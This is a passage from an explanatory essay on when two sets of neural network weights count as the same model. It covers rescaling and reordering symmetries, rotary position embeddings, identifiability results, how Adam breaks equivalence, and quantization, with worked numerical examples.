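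### What rotary position embedding rules out

Attention as described so far ignores word order. The original transformer accounts for order by adding a position-dependent vector to each token at the start. Tran, Bui and colleagues show that this doesn't affect which changes to an attention layer's weights preserve its function, since it only changes the layer's input.

Most current models instead use *rotary position embedding*, or RoPE. It groups the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score then depends on

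W^Q R (W^K)ᵀ,

where the rotation R depends on the distance between the two tokens. Because R now stands between the two matrices, M and its inverse no longer cancel in general. Take the query (1, 2) and the key (3, 4) again, and suppose the distance calls for a quarter turn, which takes the key to (−4, 3). The score is −4 + 6 = 2. After the change of basis above, the query is (3, 2) and the key (3, 1), which the quarter turn takes to (−1, 3), so the score is −3 + 6 = 3.

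A change of basis between query and key still preserves the function only if applying it before or after any RoPE rotation gives the same result. Tran, Bui and colleagues show that only rotations and rescalings within each pair of coordinates meet this condition. For a head of width 64, this reduces the freedom between query and key from 64² = 4,096 adjustable numbers to 64. The freedom between value and output is unchanged, because RoPE does not rotate the values.

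This affects estimates of how redundant a model's weights are. Van Nierop counts the independent directions in which one can move the weights without changing the function, and gets 1,473,409 for GPT-2 (1.3% of its parameters) and 201 million for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA (0.3%). But LLaMA uses RoPE, which van Nierop's formula does not account for. Correcting the query-key part lowers LLaMA's figure to about 118 million. The share is small either way, so removing the redundancy would save little space, but moving the weights in these directions can still change nearly every number in the attention layers.

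### Networks of different sizes

Sharing a function doesn't even require having the same number of weights. Give the small network a third hidden unit that duplicates h2, and split the outgoing weight of 5 between the two:

h1 = ReLU(2x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + 3x2), h3 = ReLU(x1 + 3x2), y = 4h1 + 2h2 + 3h3.

For (1, 1) this gives 4 + 8 + 12 = 24. The new list has nine numbers instead of six, and any other split that adds up to 5 would also work, including 100 and −95. Reordering and rescaling can't turn six numbers into nine, so the two lists are different models if only those changes preserve identity, but the same model if computing the same function is enough.

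Spare units also change how equivalent weight settings are connected. In the original network, one cannot get from the list to its swapped version by gradual steps without changing the function on the way. With a third unit, one can:

1. Give the third unit an outgoing weight of zero, so that its incoming weights can change freely, and turn it into a copy of h1.
2. Gradually shift the outgoing weight of 4 from h1 to the copy.
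3. The first unit is now idle, so turn it into a copy of h2 and shift the outgoing weight of 5 to it.
4. The second unit is now idle, so turn it into a copy of the old h1 and shift the 4 back from the third unit.

The first two units have now swapped places without changing the function at any point. Zhao and colleagues report a theorem of this kind for tanh networks: adding one neuron per layer to a network with no redundant neurons joins all its reordered copies into a single connected set.

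### When the function determines the weights

The transformations above preserve a network's function. A harder question is whether they connect every pair of networks that have the same function. If they do, the weights are *identifiable* up to those transformations, which means that anyone who knew the function perfectly could work out everything about the weights except, for example, the order and scale of the units.

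Robert Hecht-Nielsen began this line of research in 1990 by studying how reordering neurons divides the space of weights. In tanh networks, certain sign changes also preserve the function, and in 1993 Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen worked out how these combine with reordering. A layer of n tanh units has n! × 2ⁿ equivalent versions, or 8 for a layer of two. In 1992, Héctor Sussmann had proved that if two tanh networks with one hidden layer compute the same function, and neither has more units than it needs, they can differ only in the order of their units and in sign changes. Charles Fefferman later extended the result to deeper tanh networks under additional conditions.

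The proviso about unneeded units excludes networks with any of three kinds of unit. A dead unit, whose outgoing weights are all zero, can have any incoming weights without changing the function. Outgoing weight can be shifted between duplicate units, as with h2 and h3 above. A unit whose incoming weights are all zero contributes only a constant, which the output bias could supply instead.

The folds in a ReLU network's function help identify its weights. The small network's function consists of flat pieces that meet in folds along the lines 2x1 = x2 and x1 = −3x2. The direction of each fold gives one unit's incoming weights up to a common factor, and its sharpness gives the product of incoming and outgoing weights. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) lists a series of attacks that reconstruct an unknown ReLU network, up to reordering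 and rescaling, by sending it inputs and locating the folds.

A fold does not show which side the unit is active on, and this leaves a loophole. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives two networks with three hidden units each:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2) + ReLU(−x1 − 1) + ReLU(−x2 − 1) − 6

y = ReLU(−x1 − x2 + 2) + ReLU(x1 + 1) + ReLU(x2 + 1) − 10

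All three units in the second network have the opposite signs, which positive rescaling cannot produce. Yet the two networks give the same output for every input, such as −6 for (0, 0) and −5 for (3, 0). Because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, reversing a unit's signs changes the output by a linear term. Here the three linear terms add up to a constant, which the output bias absorbs. The first network satisfies conditions that were supposed to guarantee uniqueness under an earlier lemma.

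Ramakrishnan proves that, for networks with one hidden layer, this is the only exception besides the obvious ones, such as dead and duplicate units. It is also fragile, since a slight change to one outgoing weight would stop the terms from canceling. The small network has no such coincidence, so among networks of its size, its function determines its weights up to swapping and positive rescaling.

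### Why depth makes it harder

With more than one hidden layer, exceptions are no longer rare coincidences. A second hidden layer receives the outputs of ReLU units, which are never negative. A unit there with only positive weights is always active, so it behaves like a plain linear sum and can absorb the linear term left over when another unit's signs are reversed. For example, if a and b are outputs of the first hidden layer, then

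ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(a + 2b) = ReLU(b − a) + ReLU(2a + b)

for all a and b that are not negative. With a = 3 and b = 1, the left side is 2 + 5 and the right side is 0 + 7. No reordering or positive rescaling turns the weights on the left into those on the right. Small changes to the weights on the left don't destroy the effect either, because the always-active unit stays active and one can adjust the right side to match.

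A later layer can hide a fold made by an earlier one if all the later layer's units are inactive there. The hidden fold can then move without affecting the output. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) describe this mechanism and others in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*. They also construct networks in which each pair of neighboring layers is identifiable on its own but the whole network is not, so checking a network layer by layer cannot establish that it is identifiable.

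Grillo and Montúfar prove that every ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers are at least two units wide has a region of weight space with positive volume where the function determines the weights up to reordering and rescaling. But the exceptions mentioned earlier, which have extra redundancy despite having no removable neuron, can fill another region of positive volume in the same architecture's weight space. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments by Grigsby and others in which extra redundancy became less likely in wider networks and more likely in deeper ones.

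### The converse for attention

For a single attention layer without RoPE, the answer is clean. Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, prove that two such layers with the same number of heads compute the same function on sequences of every length if and only if one can turn one into the other by reordering heads and changing basis between query and key and between value and output. They assume that:

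- the heads are no wider than the token vectors;
- in every head, the products W^Q(W^K)ᵀ and W^VW^O have the highest rank that the head's width allows, so that no coordinate goes to waste;
- no two heads in the same layer have the same product W^Q(W^K)ᵀ.

The proof uses the fact that the outputs of heads that distribute their attention differently can cancel for every input only if each head's output is always zero. If two layers compute the same function, subtracting one from the other gives a larger layer whose output is always zero. Every head in the first layer must therefore match a head in the second that has the same two products, and full-rank matrices with the same product differ only by a change of basis.

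The exceptions resemble those for neurons. Two heads with the same query-key product attend to the same tokens in the same proportions, so only the sum of their value-output products affects the result, and that sum can be split between them in any way. A head whose value-output product is zero is dead, and its queries and keys can be anything. Tran, Vo and colleagues argue that practical models meet the assumptions because training starts from random numbers. This supports the assumptions more strongly at the start of training than at the end. Still, an exact coincidence among thousands of trained numbers would be surprising unless someone had created it, for instance by deleting a head.

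Tran, Bui and colleagues prove the corresponding theorem for attention with RoPE, which allows only rotations and rescalings of coordinate pairs between query and key. Both theorems cover one attention layer at a time, and Tran, Bui and colleagues knew of no complete account for a whole stack of layers. *Your Query Is My Key* (2026) credits Wang and Wang with a full description of the transformations available in standard transformers, including those with RoPE, and reports that these preserve the outputs to machine precision. Even a full list of transformations that work for all weights might not account for every pair of weight settings that compute the same function. The extra redundancy in deep ReLU networks occurs only at particular weight settings, and the same could be true of transformers.

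### Orbits

The *orbit* of a weight setting is the set of all settings that one can reach from it by a stated family of transformations. For the small network, with reordering and positive rescaling as the family, the orbit consists of all lists of the form

(2c, −c, d, 3d, 4/c, 5/d) with c and d positive,

together with their swapped versions. Setting c = 2 and d = 1 gives the network with doubled and halved weights.

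Being in the same orbit is an equivalence relation, as an identity condition has to be, because leaving the weights alone counts as a transformation, every transformation has an inverse, and applying two in a row gives another transformation in the family. But which weight settings share an orbit depends on the family of transformations, so the choice of family matters. Zhao and colleagues also discuss looser symmetries that preserve only the training loss, or only the outputs on certain data. Two networks in the same orbit under these symmetries can behave differently on other inputs.

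Treating each orbit as a single point gives a new space, the *quotient*, with fewer dimensions than the space of weights. The small network has six weights and two free scaling factors, so its quotient has four dimensions. Grillo and Montúfar prove that the same subtraction works for nearly all ReLU architectures. The set of functions each architecture can compute has as many dimensions as the architecture has parameters, including biases, minus the number of hidden neurons.

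It helps to label the points of this space with quantities that are the same for every member of an orbit. In the small network, one can multiply the weights along each path from an input to the output. The four products are 8 and −4 through h1, and 5 and 15 through h2. Rescaling doesn't change them, and together with the signs of the outgoing weights they determine the function. For attention without RoPE, the products W^Q(W^K)ᵀ and W^VW^O serve the same purpose. In *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, François and Ravera (2026) propose training networks directly in terms of such products, though they have not yet tested whether this helps.

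### Canonical forms

Another approach is to use a fixed rule to pick one member of each orbit, called the *canonical form*, to represent the rest. A simple rule for rescaling is that paired weights must have equal norm, where the norm of a list or matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

In the small network, the incoming weights of h1 have norm √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.236, and the outgoing weight is 4. Multiplying the incoming weights by c and dividing the outgoing one by c makes the two norms equal when c² = 4/2.236, so c ≈ 1.337. For h2 the factor is about 1.257. The balanced list is

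(2.675, −1.337, 1.257, 3.772, 2.991, 3.976).

The balanced list still gives 24 for (1, 1), apart from rounding in the last digit, and balancing the doubled and halved version produces the same list. The balanced list has the smallest sum of squares of any in the orbit, so the rule isn't arbitrary.

Reordering needs a second rule, such as putting the unit with the largest norm first. Here h2 would come first, giving the canonical form (1.257, 3.772, 2.675, −1.337, 3.976, 2.991). The idea goes back to Hecht-Nielsen. According to Zhao and colleagues, Hecht-Nielsen proved that one can choose a set of weight settings in which no two are related by symmetry. A complete rule also has to break ties between units of equal norm and remove dead units, which no rescaling can balance.

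Requiring a query matrix and its key matrix to have equal norms fixes the overall scale but not the rest of the change of basis. Without RoPE, one can fix the rest using the singular value decomposition W^Q(W^K)ᵀ = USVᵀ. The columns of U have length one and are perpendicular to each other, as are those of V, and S is diagonal with its entries in decreasing order. Setting W^Q = U√S and W^K = V√S gives every query column the same norm as its matching key column. If the nonzero entries of S are all different, only the signs of matching columns are still undetermined, and one can fix them by, for example, making the largest entry of each query column positive. The same method works for values and outputs. With RoPE, one has to work within each pair of coordinates, balancing the norms of the query and key weights and then rotating both until some chosen entry is zero.

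Shalizi suggests that canonical forms should also be close to each other when the original weight settings are. Sorting by norm violates this requirement, because if two units have almost the same norm, a tiny change to one weight can reverse their order and make the canonical forms look very different. Canonical forms are therefore awkward for comparing networks that are similar but not equivalent, so people comparing separately trained networks usually search for the best alignment instead. Rounding causes the same problem on a smaller scale, because the balanced weights are mostly irrational numbers that no file can store exactly.

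In exact arithmetic, though, comparing canonical forms shows whether two lists of weights belong to the same orbit. It shows whether they compute the same function only where the converse theorems hold. Ramakrishnan's two networks compute the same function but have different canonical forms under these rules. Gegenfurtner and colleagues found an efficient algorithm that decides directly whether two networks compute the same function, for some ReLU networks with two hidden layers known as bottleneck architectures. It also covers the cases where reordering and rescaling are not enough.

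## What functionally identical weights do not share

Two lists of weights with the same function are interchangeable in use as long as nobody changes them. But people train models further, round their weights to save memory and remove parts that seem unimportant. Applying the same operation to two equivalent networks can make them compute different functions.

Two sets of weights that compute the same function can respond differently to the same change. For example, a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b computes the same function with weights (1, 1) as with (10, 0.1), because both products are 1. Adding 0.1 to every weight changes the first product to 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 and the second to 10.1 × 0.2 = 2.02. The second product changes more because adding 0.1 doubles the smaller weight.

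### How rescaling changes training

Training also adds small amounts to the weights, and the rule for calculating them is called an *optimizer*. It uses the *gradient*, which for each weight is the rate at which the loss (a measure of the network's error) rises as that weight increases. The simplest optimizer, gradient descent, multiplies the gradient by a small number called the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weight.

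Multiplying a weight a by c and dividing its partner b by c divides the gradient of a by c. Before the rescaling, raising a by a tiny amount δ raises the output ab by δb. Afterward, the partner is b/c, so the same δ raises the output by only δb/c and changes the loss by 1/c as much. The partner's gradient is multiplied by c for the same reason. The rule also holds for whole matrices that form such a pair, such as an attention head's query and key matrices.

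Suppose the loss is (ab)²/2, so that training pushes the output towards zero. The gradients are ab² for a and a²b for b. At (1, 1) both are 1, and at (2, 0.5) they are 0.5 and 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent moves the first setting to (0.9, 0.9), with output 0.81, and the second to (1.95, 0.3), with output 0.585. To stay equivalent to the first, the second would have had to move to (1.8, 0.45). Gradient descent moved the doubled weight half as far as the original, but equivalence required moving it twice as far.

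Most language models train with Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first step this cancels the size of the gradient, so both weights move by the learning rate η whatever their scale. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, works out the result for this example:

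from (1, 1): (1 − η)(1 − η) = 1 − 2η + η²

from (c, 1/c): (c − η)(1/c − η) = 1 − η(c + 1/c) + η²

The outputs differ by η(c + 1/c − 2), which is zero only if c = 1. With η = 0.1, the difference is 0.05 for c = 2 and about 9.8 for c = 100. When c = 100, a single step takes the output from 1 to about −9 and raises the loss from 0.5 to about 40.

### Why standard optimizers cannot compensate

Kim proves that this extends beyond Adam to optimizers that compute each matrix's update from that matrix's own past and present gradients. The update may also include *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight by a fixed proportion. The theorem assumes that both networks train with the same learning rate. If a matrix is c times larger in one network than in the other, its gradients are c times smaller. To keep the networks equivalent, the optimizer would have to respond to these smaller gradients with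 an update c times larger.

Standard optimizers don't do this. Gradient descent, with or without momentum, takes smaller steps when gradients shrink. Lion uses only signs, so its steps stay the same size. Adam also fails in practice, because it adds a small constant to the number it divides by, which keeps its steps from growing without limit as the gradients approach zero.

The theorem does not apply to some unusual optimizers. One could divide each gradient by its own squared norm, though the steps would then explode near a minimum, where gradients vanish. One could instead multiply each matrix's gradient by the squared norm of its partner's gradient. The matrix's gradient shrinks by a factor of c and the partner's squared norm grows by c², so the step grows by c, as required. AdamW itself works if one knows the factor that rescaled each weight, multiplies that weight's learning rate by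 it, and divides the weight-decay coefficient and the small constant by it.

### Rescaling a language model halfway through training

To measure the effect, Kim trained a language model with 123.8 million parameters for 10,000 steps, then made four copies and trained each for another 5,000 steps with a fresh optimizer. One copy was a control. In the other three, Kim rescaled the paired matrices by a factor that grew with depth, from 1 in the first layer to about 100 in the last. Kim also rebalanced the pairs in two of these three copies, at the restart and every 50 steps. In one copy, this made the norms of the two matrices in each pair equal, and in the other it moved them halfway towards equal on a logarithmic scale.

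At the restart, the rescaling changed the loss on held-out text by less than 0.000074. After 5,000 more steps, the control had a *perplexity* (the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better) of 20.84. The rescaled copy without rebalancing reached 24.62, and it did worse than the control in all seven repetitions of the experiment. Both rebalanced copies finished at 20.85. This recovery is unsurprising because full rebalancing takes equivalent networks to the same point, but it confirms that the rescaling had destroyed nothing the model had learned.

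Rescaling worsened the training of a larger model far more. In a single run with 1.2 billion parameters, the model rescaled before training had a perplexity of 221 after 10,000 steps, compared with 24 without rescaling.

A factor of 100 is much more than ordinary training produces. In Pythia 410M, a publicly released model, the norms of query and key matrices drifted apart by a factor of up to about 6 during training, while in Pythia 1B they stayed within about 4% of each other. When the weights had not been deliberately rescaled, rebalancing them hardly changed perplexity in Kim's main comparison (22.88 without rebalancing and 22.91 with it). So the large losses show what is possible, but they don't show that released models are badly scaled.

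Even so, two runs can have similar losses and make different predictions. Kim divided the query matrices of GPT-2 774M by 8, multiplied the key matrices by 8 and trained the model for 200 steps. Its most likely next token then differed from that of a balanced version, trained on the same data, at 7.3% of positions in held-out text, compared with 0.65% for the weights as OpenAI released them. Balancing the rescaled and the released weights before training made the two runs identical. In a smaller GPT-2 model, the rescaled version ended with a slightly lower loss than the control, so the difference isn't always harmful.

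### Reordering and rotation

Swapping two hidden units doesn't change how a network trains under Adam if the running averages stored for their weights are swapped too. Adam applies the same formula to every weight, whatever its position, so each weight receives the same update as before in its new place. If the averages stay in their old positions, Adam scales each unit's steps by the other unit's past gradients, and the reordered network drifts away from the original.

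*A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) proves by induction that reordered copies of a network remain reordered copies under gradient descent. If two networks are reordered copies of each other at one step, so are their gradients, and therefore so are the networks at the next step. The argument extends to momentum and Adam, but most likely not to optimizers that are themselves trained networks. For rescaling, transforming the optimizer's stored averages is not enough. When Kim did this in a 31-million-parameter model, the rescaled copy still finished with a perplexity 0.058 higher than that of a control that had kept its averages.

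Rotating an attention head's queries and keys together, which preserves the function at least without rotary position embedding, falls in between. The original and rotated weights stay equivalent under gradient descent, because the gradient rotates with the weights and keeps its length, but not under Adam. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (1, 0). Adam's first step is then η in the first direction and zero in the second. Rotating the weights by 45 degrees makes the gradient about (0.71, 0.71), so the step should be 0.71η in each direction. Adam instead steps by η in both, because it divides each component of the gradient by its own size.

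Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, tested this with "twins", pairs of small transformers that started with the same function and learned addition modulo 47 from the same data in the same order. One pair differed by a random rotation in each head. Another differed only by random noise of about one part in ten million, to show how far tiny errors alone would drive twins apart. After one step with Adam, the rotated twins' outputs differed by about 10,000 times as much as the noisy twins' outputs. By the end of training, the products of the rotated twins' query and key matrices were 56% apart. With gradient descent, the rotated twins stayed as close as the noisy ones.

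*Optimization Geometry of Equivalent Brownian RKHS Representations* (2026) proves that Adam is equivariant only to those rotations and reflections that reorder coordinates or flip their signs. How many equivalent networks stay equivalent during training therefore depends on the optimizer.

Even reordering can change the result of other interventions, such as *merging*, which averages two models' weights. Averaging the small network from the first section, (2, −1, 1, 3, 4, 5), with itself changes nothing, but averaging it with its swapped version gives (1.5, 1, 1.5, 1, 4.5, 4.5), which outputs 22.5 instead of 24 for the input (1, 1).

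### Rounding

A network with one input x and two hidden ReLU units, with incoming weights (1.0, 0.3) and outgoing weights (1, 1), computes x + 0.3x = 1.3x for positive x. Multiplying the second unit's incoming weight by 3 and dividing its outgoing weight by 3 changes the incoming weights to (1.0, 0.9) and the outgoing weights to (1, 1/3), but the network still computes 1.3x.

Now round the incoming weights to the nearest of −1, 0 and 1:

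- The original weights become (1, 0), and the network computes 1.0x.
- The rescaled weights become (1, 1), and the network computes x + x/3 ≈ 1.333x.

Rounding removes the second unit from the original network, which makes the output 23% too small. The rescaled network's output is less than 3% too large. With a factor of 10/3, rounding would cause no error because the incoming weight would be exactly 1.

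Some quantization methods use this by first rescaling a network so that rounding its weights causes less error. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the rounding error if each weight is rounded separately.

### Using gradients to decide what matters

People also use gradients to find out which parts of a model are important, often assuming that the model relies on a component if the loss is very sensitive to that component's weights. But rescaling changes this sensitivity without changing what the component does. Kim (2026) proves in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that rescaling attention heads independently can produce any ranking of them by gradient size, as long as none of the gradients involved is zero.

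Kim tested the effect in 66 comparisons on trained text classifiers. In the median case, rescaling left only one of the three top-ranked heads in the top three, although the model's predictions stayed the same. In one example, Kim removed the 22 heads with the smallest gradients from a version of the language model ELECTRA trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The rankings before and after rescaling disagreed about four of the 22. Pruning by the original ranking left the model with 50.92% accuracy, close to guessing, while pruning by the rescaled ranking left it with 94.84%.

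The disagreement is about which heads to remove. Removing the *same* head from both networks would have the same effect, because it contributes the same amount to the output in both. Kim switched off each head in turn, measured the effect on the model, and found the same top three heads in all 66 comparisons. Multiplying the norm of each block of weights by the norm of its gradient also worked, because the scale factors cancel. In the two-weight example, a scores 1 × 1 = 1 at (1, 1) and 2 × 0.5 = 1 at (2, 0.5).

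Gradient-based explanations that measure how the output would change with the input don't have this problem. They can be used, for instance, to find the words in a review that most affected its classification. These gradients depend only on the function the network computes, so they are the same for any two equivalent networks.

### Exact on paper, approximate in storage

The rescaled networks are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but a computer may be unable to store the rescaled weights exactly. Doubling a number in BFloat16, the 16-bit format described earlier, raises its exponent by one and leaves the other bits unchanged. Scaling by 2, 4 or 8 is therefore exact unless a number becomes too large or too small for the format.

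Scaling by 3 is different because it can require rounding. Tripling the incoming weights of h1 in the small network gives 6 and −3, which BFloat16 can store, but the outgoing weight should become 4/3, and the nearest available value is 1.3359375. For the input (1, 1), the stored weights give 3 × 1.3359375 + 20 = 24.0078125 instead of 24, even without further rounding errors. Tripling a weight and then dividing it by 3 doesn't always restore the original either. For example, three times 1.359375 is 4.078125, which BFloat16 stores as 4.0625, and dividing that by 3 and rounding again gives 1.3515625.

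Reordering the units does not change any stored number, but it can change the output because the machine may add the units' contributions in a different order. Suppose three units contribute 256, 1 and −256, and the machine rounds every sum to BFloat16. The format has no value between 256 and 258, so 256 + 1 rounds to 256, and adding −256 gives 0. If the 1 comes last, the total is 1. Machines usually add with more precision than this, which makes such errors much smaller but does not eliminate them.

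The error from tripling and storing the weights changes the function they define in exact arithmetic, so the stored lists are no longer strictly equivalent. Reordering preserves that function, and its error may change only the function as executed.

Such rescaling usually has tiny effects in practice. In Kim's tests for *Same Function, Different Gradients*, it changed no classifications. It changed next-token predictions in only one of the tests on text-generating models, where about 1 in 2,000 changed. Rescaling by 8, a power of two, introduced no storage errors, so such errors did not cause the 7.3% disagreement in GPT-2 774M.

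### Do these differences belong to the model?

A *disposition* is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. A glass, for example, is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Weights seem to have dispositions too, such as a tendency to lose accuracy when rounded. If such dispositions are properties of the model, then by Leibniz's law two networks that differ in them cannot be the same model, even if they compute the same function.

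One can reply that these dispositions belong to the model together with an optimizer or a rounding rule. Rotated twins remain functionally identical under gradient descent but not under Adam, so it makes no sense to ask whether they "train differently" without naming an optimizer. Using the same settings on both networks may also not amount to treating them the same way. If two rooms are equally warm, and one thermostat reads 20 degrees Celsius and the other 68 degrees Fahrenheit, turning each down by 5 has different effects. For AdamW, Kim's adjusted learning rates convert between the scales. For the rounding example, one can stretch the second unit's grid to −3, 0 and 3. The 0.9 then rounds to 0, and the network computes 1.0x, like the original.

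*An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) goes further, suggesting that networks with the same outputs can reasonably count as the same. Any difference in how they train is then noise that a better optimizer would remove. On this view, the twins separate because of a flaw in Adam, not because of any difference between them.

The reply is convincing for someone who knows how the two networks are related. But someone who downloads a single file doesn't know whether or how it was rescaled, and will probably fine-tune it with ordinary settings, so the scale of the weights matters to them. The disposition can still be a difference between the two sets of weights even though it depends on something besides them. Solubility is a difference between salt and sand, even though salt needs water to dissolve. The input-output function also depends on an architecture as well as the weights.

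However, not every disposition should count. For the input (1, 1), an intervention that sets the first number in the list to zero reduces the small network's output to 20 and its swapped version's output to 19. If this difference counted, any change to a model's list of numbers would make it a different model, even a reordering that nobody would notice in use or in training.

A workable condition between these extremes has to specify which interventions matter. For example, it could require two sets of weights to compute the same function both now and after any amount of training with AdamW at standard settings. This is an equivalence relation if the optimizer starts fresh and the data are fixed. It treats reordered networks as the same model and generally treats rescaled ones as different. The training requirement is irrelevant to someone who only wants answers from a model, but it matters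 to an archive that might resume the model's training. Such an archive should keep the weights at their original scale, along with the optimizer's running averages.

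## Quantization: rounding the weights

People who run a model on their own computers usually use a smaller copy with rounded weights. Engineers call this rounding *quantization*. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, shrank Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from about 16 gigabytes to about 5 by storing most weights in roughly 4 bits each instead of 16. Unlike lossless compression, quantization discards information, so nobody can recover the original weights from the rounded ones.

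### Rounding four weights by hand

Take a block of four weights, (0.30, −0.82, 1.75, 0.11). Four bits can distinguish 16 integers, and a simple scheme uses the 15 from −7 to 7:

1. Divide the largest absolute value in the block, 1.75, by 7. The result, 0.25, is the *scale*.
2. Divide every weight by the scale, which gives 1.2, −3.28, 7 and 0.44.
3. Round to the nearest integers: 1, −3, 7 and 0.
4. Store these integers together with the scale.
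5. When the model runs, multiply back. The weights are now 0.25, −0.75, 1.75 and 0.

For b bits, the formulas are

s = max|w| / (2^(b−1) − 1), q = round(w/s), ŵ = s × q,

where q is the stored integer and ŵ is the weight that the network uses. No weight moves by more than half a step, which is 0.125 here. Each extra bit roughly halves the step.

The scale depends on the largest weight, so one unusually large weight can make the rounding too coarse for the rest of its block. If the block also contained a 14, the scale would be 2, and 0.30, −0.82 and 0.11 would all become zero. Quantization software therefore uses small blocks, often of 32 weights. If the scale takes up 16 bits, a block needs 32 × 4 + 16 = 144 bits, or 4.5 per weight, which is why "4-bit" files are a little larger than the name suggests.

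### Rounding the activations too

The scheme above is *weight-only* quantization. The rounding happens once, before anyone uses the model, and produces another list of numbers that fits the original architecture. Some schemes also round the *activations*, the temporary values that pass between layers. These depend on the input, so the software has to round them during every forward pass.

The effect of quantizing both weights and activations can be tiny. *QAM-W* (2026) reports that SmoothQuant, which uses 8 bits for both, raised the perplexity of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct only from 6.783 to 6.793. But activation quantization changes the architecture as well as the weights. In exact arithmetic, the output of a ReLU network varies continuously with its input, whatever its weights, while the output of a network that rounds its activations jumps from one value to the next. In practice, weight-only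 and activation quantization overlap. llama.cpp mainly uses weight-only quantization, according to Kurt, but some of its routines briefly round activations to 8 bits.

### Using sample text to choose the rounding

Rounding to the nearest value keeps the error in each weight small, but users care about the error in the output. *Calibration* uses sample inputs to determine how to distribute the rounding errors.

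Suppose a unit computes y = 0.35x1 + 0.35x2, the rounding step is 0.25, and x1 and x2 are equal in every sample. Plain rounding turns both weights into 0.25, so the output for (1, 1) falls from 0.70 to 0.50. A calibrated method could round the first weight to 0.25, add the lost 0.10 to the second weight, and round the resulting 0.45 to 0.50. The output is then 0.75, much closer to the original. But calibration can increase the error on inputs unlike the samples. For (0, 1), the original gives 0.35, plain rounding gives 0.25, and the calibrated version gives 0.50.

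*GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) is a method of this kind for large models. It uses approximate second-order information, which describes how errors in different weights combine. It can quantize a model with 175 billion parameters to 3 or 4 bits per weight in about four GPU hours. *AWQ* (2023) rescales channels before rounding to protect the weights that matter most.

In llama.cpp, calibration takes the form of an *importance matrix*. The software runs the original model on a sample text and records statistics of its activations, which give each weight an importance h. It then looks for the scale and integers that minimize

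Σ h(w − sq)²

over the block. The guide from Qwen, the developer of a family of open models, recommends sample text that is representative of the intended use.

Developers can also prepare a model for rounding while training it. In *quantization-aware training*, the forward pass uses rounded weights, but the optimizer updates unrounded copies, because rounding would erase most of its small updates. If the developer meant to release only the rounded weights, it would be odd to call the unrounded ones "the original".

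### One original, many 4-bit versions

A model has no single 4-bit version because there are so many choices in how to quantize it. Some formats, for example, store an offset m as well as a scale s, so that ŵ = sq + m with q between 0 and 15. For the block above, m would be −0.82 and s about 0.171, and the weights would become roughly (0.38, −0.82, 1.75, 0.04) instead of (0.25, −0.75, 1.75, 0).

Kurt made four 4-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with llama.cpp's standard formats. They solved between 75.66% and 77.41% of a set of school mathematics problems, while the original solved 77.63%. Differences between methods can be larger. *QAM-W* reports that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct has a perplexity of 6.98 after GPTQ, 7.21 after AWQ and 8.45 after plain rounding, all at about 4.13 bits per weight.

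Two files quantized from the same weights to the same named format can still differ. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, tried to reproduce 23 published quantizations of Qwen3.5-0.8B. They had the publisher's unquantized file, its importance matrix, the software release and the name of each format, but none of their files matched. The publisher had given some tensors more bits than the standard recipe does. When Liu and Tsai copied the number format of each tensor from the published files, all 23 matched bit for bit.

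For an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, four good-faith rebuilds produced three different results, none of which matched the published file. The rebuilds differed only in the type of processor and in a compiler setting that lets the machine calculate a × b + c with one rounding instead of two. Rounding once instead of twice can change which scale seems best for a block, and therefore which integers are stored. The importance matrix can also vary. When Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text, its values typically differed from the published ones by about 0.006%, but using it changed 141 of the 335 tensors in the quantized file. None of the 198 popular repositories they examined recorded the full build environment.

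Most of this variation is harmless. In one test, the compiler setting changed the perplexity only from 10.744 to 10.750. But because of the variation, "the 4-bit version of this model" usually doesn't identify a single list of numbers, even when the format is named.

### Two originals, one rounded version

Rounding also maps many different values to the same one. Both 0.30 and 0.34 become 0.25 on a grid with step 0.25, as do about 190 different BFloat16 values between 0.125 and 0.375.

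Suppose models A and B have the same weights except that A has 0.30 where B has 0.34. The largest weight in the block is 1.75 in both, so the scale is the same and they have the same quantized version: Q(A) = Q(B). Now suppose that quantizing a model leaves it the same model. Then

A = Q(A) = Q(B) = B,

so A and B are the same model. But they have different weights and, unless the changed weight happens not to matter, different functions.

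Accepting this conclusion for a difference of 0.04 in one weight, which hardly seems enough to make a second model, can mean accepting it for much larger differences. Some recipes divide the largest weight by 8 instead of 7, which makes the step in this block about 0.219 instead of 0.25. With a step of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.37 round to the same value. With a step of 0.219, 0.37 and 0.54 round to the same value, and with a step of 0.25, so do 0.54 and 0.62. If both recipes preserve identity, a model with a weight of 0.30 is therefore the same as one with 0.62 in its place. Longer chains can link very different settings, one weight at a time. Fixing a single recipe would stop the chain, because "has the same quantized version under this recipe" is an equivalence relation, but the choice of recipe would then decide which originals are the same model.

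Another response is to deny that quantization preserves identity. This is consistent, and it is the only possible answer if R is sameness of numbers. But it conflicts with how people talk, since someone who runs a 4-bit copy of Llama at home will say they are running Llama. Developers also often keep weights in 32 bits during training and round them to 16 for release, which on this view means they never released the model they trained.

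Adding lineage to the identity condition blocks the argument at a different step. If a model is a list of numbers with a particular history, Q(A) and Q(B) are different models even though their numbers are identical, because one came from A and the other from B. A can then be the same model as Q(A) without being the same as B. The drawback is that two files with the same contents can hold different models, and nobody could tell which is which by examining or running them.

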